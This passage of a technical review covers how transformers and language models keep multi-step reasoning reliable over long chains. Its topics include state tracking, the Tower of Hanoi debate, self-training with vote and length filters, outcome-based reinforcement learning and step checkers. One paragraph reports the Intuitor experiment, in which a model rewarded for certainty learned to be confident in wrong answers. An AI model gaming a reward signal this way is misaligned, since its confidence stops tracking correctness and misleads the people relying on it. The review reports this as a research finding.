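The reminder also prevented failures when irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when Serval added neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later failed again. A program that knew the right count supplied the reminders, so the experiment shows that the model can use a clearly stated count, but not that it can keep track of the count on its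 own.

### Finding one clause among many

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* analyzes how a model finds relevant information in a much simpler setting. Each problem lists a chain of variables, with a clause for each link that describes how to get the next variable's value from the current one. The model writes the values one at a time. For each value, it has to find the clause that contains the next action and the clause that contains the current value, and ignore the rest.

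Attention divides its weight among all the clauses. Suppose a model gives each of the two clauses it needs 1,000 times as much weight as an irrelevant one. With two irrelevant clauses, about 0.1% of the total weight goes to them. With 200, they get 9%. If the ratio is only 20 to 1, those shares rise to 5% and 83%. A model with either ratio could solve short problems, but only the one with the higher ratio would be likely to solve long ones.

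The paper's Theorem 1.2 connects this sharpness to the algebra of the task. In one kind of task, the value is a position on a dial and each action turns the dial by a certain number of places. These turns form a cyclic group, and only one of them leads from a given position to another. In the other kind, each action is a permutation, or rearrangement, of a set of items, and the value is the place of one item. With five items, 24 of the 120 permutations move an item from place 2 to place 4.

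For the dial, a model trained on chains of one and two steps can solve chains of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the number of symbols in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For permutations, the theorem proves success only up to a fixed multiple of the training length, which is two in the formal version. It doesn't prove that the model must fail on longer chains.

According to the paper, this happens because many wrong clauses give the right answer in the permutation task. A model that attends to them still answers correctly in training, so training doesn't sharpen its focus. In longer problems, that weak focus becomes too diluted.

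This explanation seems incomplete. In the paper's experiments, the dial had six positions and the permutations had five items, so a random clause had a one in six chance of giving the right next value for the dial and a one in five chance for the permutations. Distractors were therefore almost equally common in both tasks. The proof also relies on networks storing the permutation rule in a less balanced form, which makes it harder to divide attention properly between the action and the current value.

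In the experiments, one-layer networks trained on five-step chains were almost perfect on dial problems with up to 160 steps, but got much less far on permutations. On longer permutation problems, attention to the correct action weakened towards the end of the chain, while on the dial it stayed fairly even. Attention to the current value showed the opposite pattern, so these measurements only partly support the theory. The paper also proves that a model can extend its range by training on its own solutions.

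### Perfect operations, failing chains

An older experiment found a similar gap between single steps and chains in large language models. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every result is a whole number from 1 to 9. These expressions are built from 118 possible single operations: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all 118 right. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on whole expressions fell quickly as the number of operations grew, even with worked examples in the prompt.

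Stechly and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors can't be the cause, and that the model failed to learn the procedure from the examples. But the 118 questions test each operation on its own. In a long expression, the model also has to find the innermost operation and copy everything else. It could make mistakes in either step, and those mistakes could accumulate.

The same model did much better on coin flips, where the state is only heads or tails. It was perfect on problems with up to four flips and stayed above 90% until they reached 31. Another task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so the string the model was building grew with every word. Accuracy fell quickly, and the answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

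### States that stay the same size

Newer models can repeat a step many times when the state is small and they write it out in full each time. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to track four letters in four boxes through a list of instructions, each swapping the contents of two boxes. There are 24 possible arrangements and six possible swaps, so the rule has 144 cases. The prompt contained worked examples with two, three and four swaps. At each step the model restated the swap and wrote the whole new arrangement.

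Xin also altered one arrangement partway through each solution and let the model continue. The last column shows how often the model applied all the remaining swaps correctly to the altered arrangement, averaged over problems of 2 to 24 swaps.

| Model | Correct answers after 24 swaps (%) | Continued correctly from an altered state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.3 | 98.4 |
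| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0 | 85.4 |

The two best models almost never lost track, although the longest problems had six times as many swaps as the longest example. Without written steps, even they did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

A wrong arrangement is still one of the 24 the rule can handle, so a single error doesn't make the next step unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues planted many errors in the history, so the two results are compatible.

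Writing out the full state may also help, and the previous theorem gives a reason why. Its permutation task tracks the place of one item, and many permutations have the same effect on that item. Xin's models write the whole arrangement, and only one permutation turns a given arrangement into another, which makes this the easier kind of task in the theorem's terms. The theorem covers tiny networks trained from scratch, so it can't predict how these models behave.

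Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model in the table, seems to have made most of its errors late in long chains. It scored 30% on 24 swaps. If its error rate had been constant, about 78% of its solutions would have been right up to the altered step, assuming that Xin spread the alterations evenly, but 94% were. The step may therefore have become harder for this model as the text grew, even though the state stayed the same size.

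Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a state with far more possible values. Their model had to calculate MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by carrying four 32-bit numbers through 64 rounds. In their main experiment, ordinary code did the arithmetic, and the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy the numbers correctly from one to the next. The state has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so it almost never repeats, but its size stays constant.

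The runs used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Of the 34 runs through one provider that produced a fingerprint, 21 were correct. If errors were independent, this would mean about one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint, but some were development runs that the researchers had stopped, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 62%.

Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Without it, runs collapsed within the first 24 calls. Moving the reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't help, even though the state and the words stayed the same. Qwen3's thinking models worked well on the running sum without their earlier reasoning, because their training had prepared them for its absence. The difference suggests that a model's training determines which changes in the surrounding text it can handle.

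Some runs also lost their place. In seven long runs, all of them unsuccessful, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A 2025 dispute centred on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a short state and a very long solution. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) gives the usual recursive solution. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number.

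Shojaee and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning models produce only an "illusion of thinking", because they eventually fail as puzzles like this get longer. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models evidently had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to carry it out.

A sudden collapse is weak evidence for either side, because a small constant error rate would also produce one. Here is the chance of a perfect solution if every move is 99.9% reliable:

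| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

A model can also reach its token limit. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens. A test with healed histories, like the one for the running sum, would show whether late moves are really harder.

Even in the middle of a million-move solution, a Tower of Hanoi solver needs only the current arrangement, the last move and the smallest disk's direction of travel to determine the next move. If the smallest disk moved last, the next move is the only legal move of any other disk. Otherwise, the smallest disk moves one peg along, always in the same direction. That direction depends only on whether the number of disks is odd or even.

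### Passing on only the state

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this property to complete a Tower of Hanoi solution with about a million moves. Each call to the model received only a minimal state, so the input didn't grow as the solution progressed. This is good evidence that a model can repeat a step very many times, but it doesn't test how models handle long transcripts, since the model had no transcript to read.

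A short input doesn't prevent occasional errors. With an error rate of one in ten million per move, a run of a million moves would still fail about 10% of the time, so a run this long also needs a way to catch errors, such as comparing several answers to the same step.

Someone also has to decide what information each call needs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes that the model write its own summaries. Models reason more reliably when the text is short, so a model that reads only a short text can teach the same model on a long task. PENCIL also keeps the text short by erasing finished work, but it relies on the model to mark what to erase.

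Some tasks have no short state to pass on. In Serval's ledger, the model had to recognize any code that had appeared before, so the information it needed grew with every new record. It wrongly flagged one new code as a repeat in the first half of the runs, but 39 in the second half. It also missed 20 of 80 repeats of codes from 150 records earlier. For repeats of codes from 5 or 40 records earlier, its miss rate was no higher in the second half than in the first. Putting a list of the earlier codes before each record reduced these errors but made the count fail in every run.

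## Extending the range when only easy problems have reliable labels

Most of the repairs in earlier sections, such as Shintani's extra three-digit sums and DAgger's expert, needed correct answers to harder problems. When people can label only easy problems, the simplest source of answers to the harder ones is the model itself.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 14 million parameters on 2 million correctly answered sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits. They wrote both the numbers and the answers with the ones digit first. The model then answered 50,000 random 17-digit sums, and the researchers put its unchecked answers into the training data. After more training, the model answered 18-digit sums, and the process repeated. The researchers kept the correct short sums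 in the training data throughout. After about 84 rounds, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without column labels, position coupling or a scratchpad.

### One digit at a time

A model trained on 16-digit sums gets most 17-digit sums right, so most of its own labels for them are correct. After it trains on those labels, 18-digit sums are only one digit beyond its training range. Having it label 50-digit sums right away would fill the training data with wrong answers. In terms of the error bounds, each round involves a small shift instead of a large one, but the wrong labels add a new source of error.

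In later rounds, the model stayed above 99% accuracy on more lengths beyond its training range than it had at first, so Lee and colleagues could increase the length by several digits at a time and reach long sums in far fewer rounds. But they chose the new lengths by looking at the model's true accuracy, and they acknowledge that a developer without the answers would need some other signal.

Self-training can extend a rule that already works slightly beyond the training range, but it can't supply a missing rule because it adds no outside information. Xiao and Liu's theorem that short examples can't determine the answers to longer problems still applies, since every new label comes from a model trained on the short ones. If Shintani's model labelled its own three-digit sums, it would keep writing a carry flag in the hundreds place and then train on that error. Self-training also wouldn't help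 a coin counter with a separate token for each number if it hasn't learned that 21 follows 20.

### Votes and length checks

Other tasks needed a way to remove bad labels. The table shows how far the models got.

| Task | Correct labels up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, lowest digit first | 16 digits | Almost perfect at 100 digits | Not needed |
| Addition, highest digit first | 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Above 98% up to 70 digits |
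| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits | Almost perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
| Mazes with longer paths | 9 moves | Collapsed | Worked up to 30 moves |

One filter discards any answer that is much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. When these models fail on longer problems, they often leave out digits or whole steps, so their wrong answers tend to be too short. The filter can be used without knowing the correct answers, but it relies on problems of the same size having solutions of similar length.

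The other filter is a vote. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random seeds and kept a label only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the labels that passed the vote were correct. A long answer can be wrong in many ways, so models that fail independently will rarely agree on the same wrong answer.

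Even with filters, multiplication needed smaller increments than addition. Going directly from 5 × 5-digit to 6 × 6-digit problems worked badly, so the researchers lengthened only one factor at first, starting with 6 × 1 and working up to 6 × 6.

A vote can't remove an error that all the models share, such as the failure on long carries in Price and colleagues' multiplication models. It may also discard the rare cases most needed for training, because models are likely to disagree on them.

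For mazes, a program can check an answer without knowing the solution. These mazes have no loops, so only one route connects two points without revisiting a point. Checking that every move follows an open connection worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. A unanimous vote among three models did about as well as the program.

### How wrong labels build up

If accuracy in each of the 84 rounds were 99% of the previous round's, it would end at about 43%. At 99.9%, it would end at about 92%. Lee and colleagues call this build-up an "error avalanche". In their addition runs, the model's accuracy at the next length was usually lower than that of the labels it had just trained on.

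The kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number. In one test, the researchers replaced labels for 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well when 80% of those labels were wrong. At the same label accuracy, the model's own mistakes hurt performance more than random ones. Most of its wrong digits were off by one, and missing digits clustered near the end of the answer. Random errors are harder to learn because they have no such pattern, which probably explains why they had little effect on the model.

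Later rounds didn't correct these mistakes. The model's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly fell further as training continued. It could still do well on longer sums, apparently by treating the wrong labels as exceptions, and it tolerated more bad labels after 20 rounds than after five. But models that started below 98% accuracy on the next length got worse when given more self-labelled data.

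A model's confidence is a riskier guide than agreement between models. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes an experiment with Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being certain of its answers. The reward rose steadily during training, but accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to be confident in wrong answers.

### Do the longer sums include long carries?

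Long carry chains are rare in random sums of any length, so a model could progress from 16 to 100 digits with little practice on them. Lee and colleagues tested for this on models that started with 10-digit sums and trained on their own answers up to 19 digits. They did not test the model that reached 100 digits. The test had at least 500 sums for each carry-chain length, up to 20 columns.

Accuracy was almost perfect at every length when the lowest digit came first, which fits the explanation in the section on long carries. When the highest digit came first, accuracy dropped to 80% on sums where the carry crossed the whole number. Most of the decimal Neural GPUs did much worse, but the drop still means self-training had left a weakness that random sums would almost never reveal. It is unknown whether the 100-digit model can carry across 100 columns.

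### Doubling the length at each stage

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that self-training can double the length of problems a model can solve at each stage. Its Theorem 1.3 covers the permutation task from the previous section, in which a model follows one item through a list of rearrangements. After training on problems of length 2ᵏ that it has labelled itself, the model can solve problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹. It can therefore go from 2 steps to 1,024 in nine doublings, whereas adding one step per round would take 1,022 rounds.

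The jump to problems twice as long is safe because, by the end of a stage, less than 1% of the model's attention goes to irrelevant clauses. Doubling the length roughly doubles that share, which still leaves enough attention on the two clauses the model needs. Training at the new length then brings the share back down.

The training procedure in the theorem also avoids an error avalanche. Each later stage includes the rest of the longer problem as a distraction but trains only on the second step, so no label depends on a long chain of earlier answers.

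The assumptions are strong:

- The network has one layer and no position encoding. It first learns the step rule from correctly labelled one-step problems, and later training doesn't change that part of the network.
- Only a selected part of the attention mechanism is trainable, and training follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples.
- The vocabulary is very large, while the number of places an item can occupy grows extremely slowly with it. Each link in a chain uses a new variable name, so the vocabulary also limits how long a chain can be.

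The paper measures accuracy on each step with all earlier steps correct, as the first-mistake bound requires. The guaranteed error per step is small enough that, for a large vocabulary, the sum of these errors over a whole chain can also be small.

The item is always in one of the same few places, so the state stays within the training range and only the surrounding text grows. The theorem therefore does not cover a counter that passes 20. In experiments with five items, several doublings gave the model about the same range on permutations as on the easier dial task.

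### Rewards for the right answer

Reinforcement learning can work with less detailed labels. The model writes its own steps and receives a reward if the final answer is correct, so nobody has to write a solution. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of training can depend heavily on easy problems.

Their theory uses a simple task. The model reads a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains. Given a starting point, it has to name the end of that point's chain. Before training, it is slightly biased toward moving forward, but it sometimes jumps elsewhere and is then equally likely to finish at the end of either chain.

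Suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and jumps otherwise. Starting three steps from the end, it makes no jumps in 0.8³ = 51.2% of attempts. Half of the remaining attempts also finish at the right end by luck, so it earns the reward 75.6% of the time. Starting fifty steps from the end, it earns the reward 50.0007% of the time. On long chains, a model that usually steps forward therefore earns almost the same reward as one that moves at random, so training on this reward barely reinforces good steps.

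Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward reliably from any starting point. The training time grows as a polynomial in the length of the chain. They also prove that if every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time is exponential in that length.

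They also trained language models on systems of equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. A system's complexity measures how much reasoning the answer needs. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the other had the same general design but had learned only from worked solutions to simpler systems.

| Model | Training problems | Test complexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
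| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Complexity 15 only | 15 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6 |
| Trained on simpler solutions | Complexity 20 only | 20 | 43.2 |
| Trained on simpler solutions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8 |
| Trained on simpler solutions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7 |

The models in the rows for complexities 1 to 10 and 1 to 17 never received a reward for a problem as hard as the test. Both did far better than the models trained only on the hardest problems, and almost as well as those trained on the full range. In a restricted version of the task, the researchers had a language model examine 100 correct solutions. It judged that 98 traced the chain of variables back to a known value and then calculated forward, a procedure that can work at any length.

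Training problems can also be too easy. In the experiments, training only on very simple problems failed to carry over to the hardest ones, even though the theorem allows all the training problems to lie close to the end of the chain. The theoretical model treats every point the same way by design, so it has far fewer ways to learn a rule that works only on short chains.

### Training on states the solver visits

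In *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for useful training examples in the solver's own attempts. In their system, a language model reads a Sudoku or a maze once, and a small network then revises a complete draft answer many times. Their method, FOCUS, saves the drafts the network produces during training. It measures how much each draft improves over the next few revisions, picks the one whose improvement is closest to a target, and resumes training from that draft.

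With Qwen3-1.7B as the language model, FOCUS solved 64.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 7.2% for a version that learned only from the final draft. On mazes, the scores were 91.1% and 86.0%. FOCUS also learned from the predictions of a second, already trained solver, so the choice of drafts may not explain the whole difference.

With everything else the same, choosing drafts at random gave 61.1% on Sudoku and 87.1% on mazes. Choosing them carefully therefore added three or four points in a single training run. With 1,000 test puzzles, the Sudoku difference could be due to chance.

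This is close to DAgger, because the solver produces the states and the correct answers show where each one should lead. FOCUS uses the known solution of every training puzzle to choose drafts and to train on them. It helps a solver recover from its unfinished or wrong drafts, but Chen and colleagues don't test it on puzzles harder than its training puzzles. FOCUS could reach correct states from harder problems only if someone had already solved those problems.

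### Checking steps instead of taking them

Another way to use easy labels is to train a step checker, usually called a process reward model, to judge whether a single step is right. The checker can then filter self-made labels, choose between solutions or provide rewards. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to get the checker's training labels. People can mark each step as correct or incorrect, or a language model can continue from the step many times to estimate how promising it is. The second method normally needs a known final answer to tell good continuations from bad ones, so both methods are easiest to apply to easy problems.

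A checker may find a mistake more easily than a solver can avoid it, but both read almost the same text. To judge the step from 21 to 22, the checker has to read both numbers. If its training stopped at 20, the step is as unfamiliar to the checker as to the solver. The checker can therefore fail on the same steps as the solver, where checking would be most useful.

In the earlier example of fifty steps, the solver was right 99.9% of the time on 45 familiar steps and 80% of the time on five unfamiliar ones, so it completed about 31% of its chains correctly. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct step, and the solver tries again after each rejection. If the checker catches 90% of errors on every step, the success rate rises to about 88%. If it still catches 90% on familiar steps but only half on unfamiliar ones, the rate is about 55%. The weakened checker is still worth having, but judging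 it by its score on easy problems would greatly overstate its value.

According to Lee and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that a reward model trained on easier mathematics problems transferred well to harder ones and helped a solver improve through reinforcement learning. But the steps in harder school problems often use familiar algebra, so this transfer doesn't show that a reward model can judge steps unlike any it has seen.

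Developers may also rely most on checkers for the kinds of problems on which the checkers have been tested least. *VeriGate* (2026) adds a step checker to a standard form of reinforcement learning, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. The method uses the checker's scores only in that case and otherwise compares the solver's answers with the correct one. This sensibly limits the checker's influence, but it means the checker's scores are used only on the problems that are hardest for the solver.

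Newer tests use harder problems than several earlier ones, which used school mathematics or problems only slightly harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and counts a solution as wrong if any step is wrong. Scores depend on the prompt as well as on difficulty. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged solutions to olympiad-level problems, scoring 69.0 out of 100 when it was prompted to identify the bad step but 36.6 when it was prompted to give a decision on every step. To measure the effect of unfamiliar steps, a researcher would have to keep the prompt fixed, train the checker only on easy problems, and compare its errors on familiar and unfamiliar steps.

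### Why pretrained models often do better

The small networks in earlier sections learned only from their training problems. A pretrained model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, including long numbers, complicated plans and worked solutions to hard problems, so training on easy examples may only need to teach it which of its existing skills to use. Hase and colleagues concluded in 2024 that easy training data can be unreasonably effective for hard tasks. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained Llama models extended their range in fewer rounds than the small Transformer, and that a model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 1 billion.

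*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence from planning. Each problem lists the steps of a task, how long each takes and which ones must wait for others. The model must find the shortest possible total time, which is the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps. The researchers measured complexity as the number of steps plus the number of connections between them, and trained Qwen models on 802 problems of complexity 14 or lower.

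Three of the four training methods also improved results on harder plans, and reinforcement learning generalized best. The fourth method did not, but it trained models on questions and answers without reasoning, so they had no steps to repeat. Accuracy still fell as plans became more complex, and an improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that training on easy problems works as well as training on hard ones.

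The same models did much worse when the problem looked different. The researchers wrote each plan in ordinary language, as a graph and as computer code. The procedure was identical in all three, but training on graphs or code rarely carried over reliably to plans in ordinary language. One model trained on graphs added up all the times when given a plan in ordinary language, as if no steps could overlap. Transfer improved when training also included some plans in ordinary language. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language plans after 40 training steps on graphs and 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone.

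For these models, making a plan larger in a familiar form was a smaller change than putting the same plan in a new form. This favours training on easy problems when the hard ones look similar and pretraining has already covered the steps they need. But Qwen's training data isn't public, so we can't tell from Lin and colleagues' results whether the models learned to handle unfamiliar steps or had already been trained on similar ones. The results from the small networks don't have this ambiguity, but they are more mixed.
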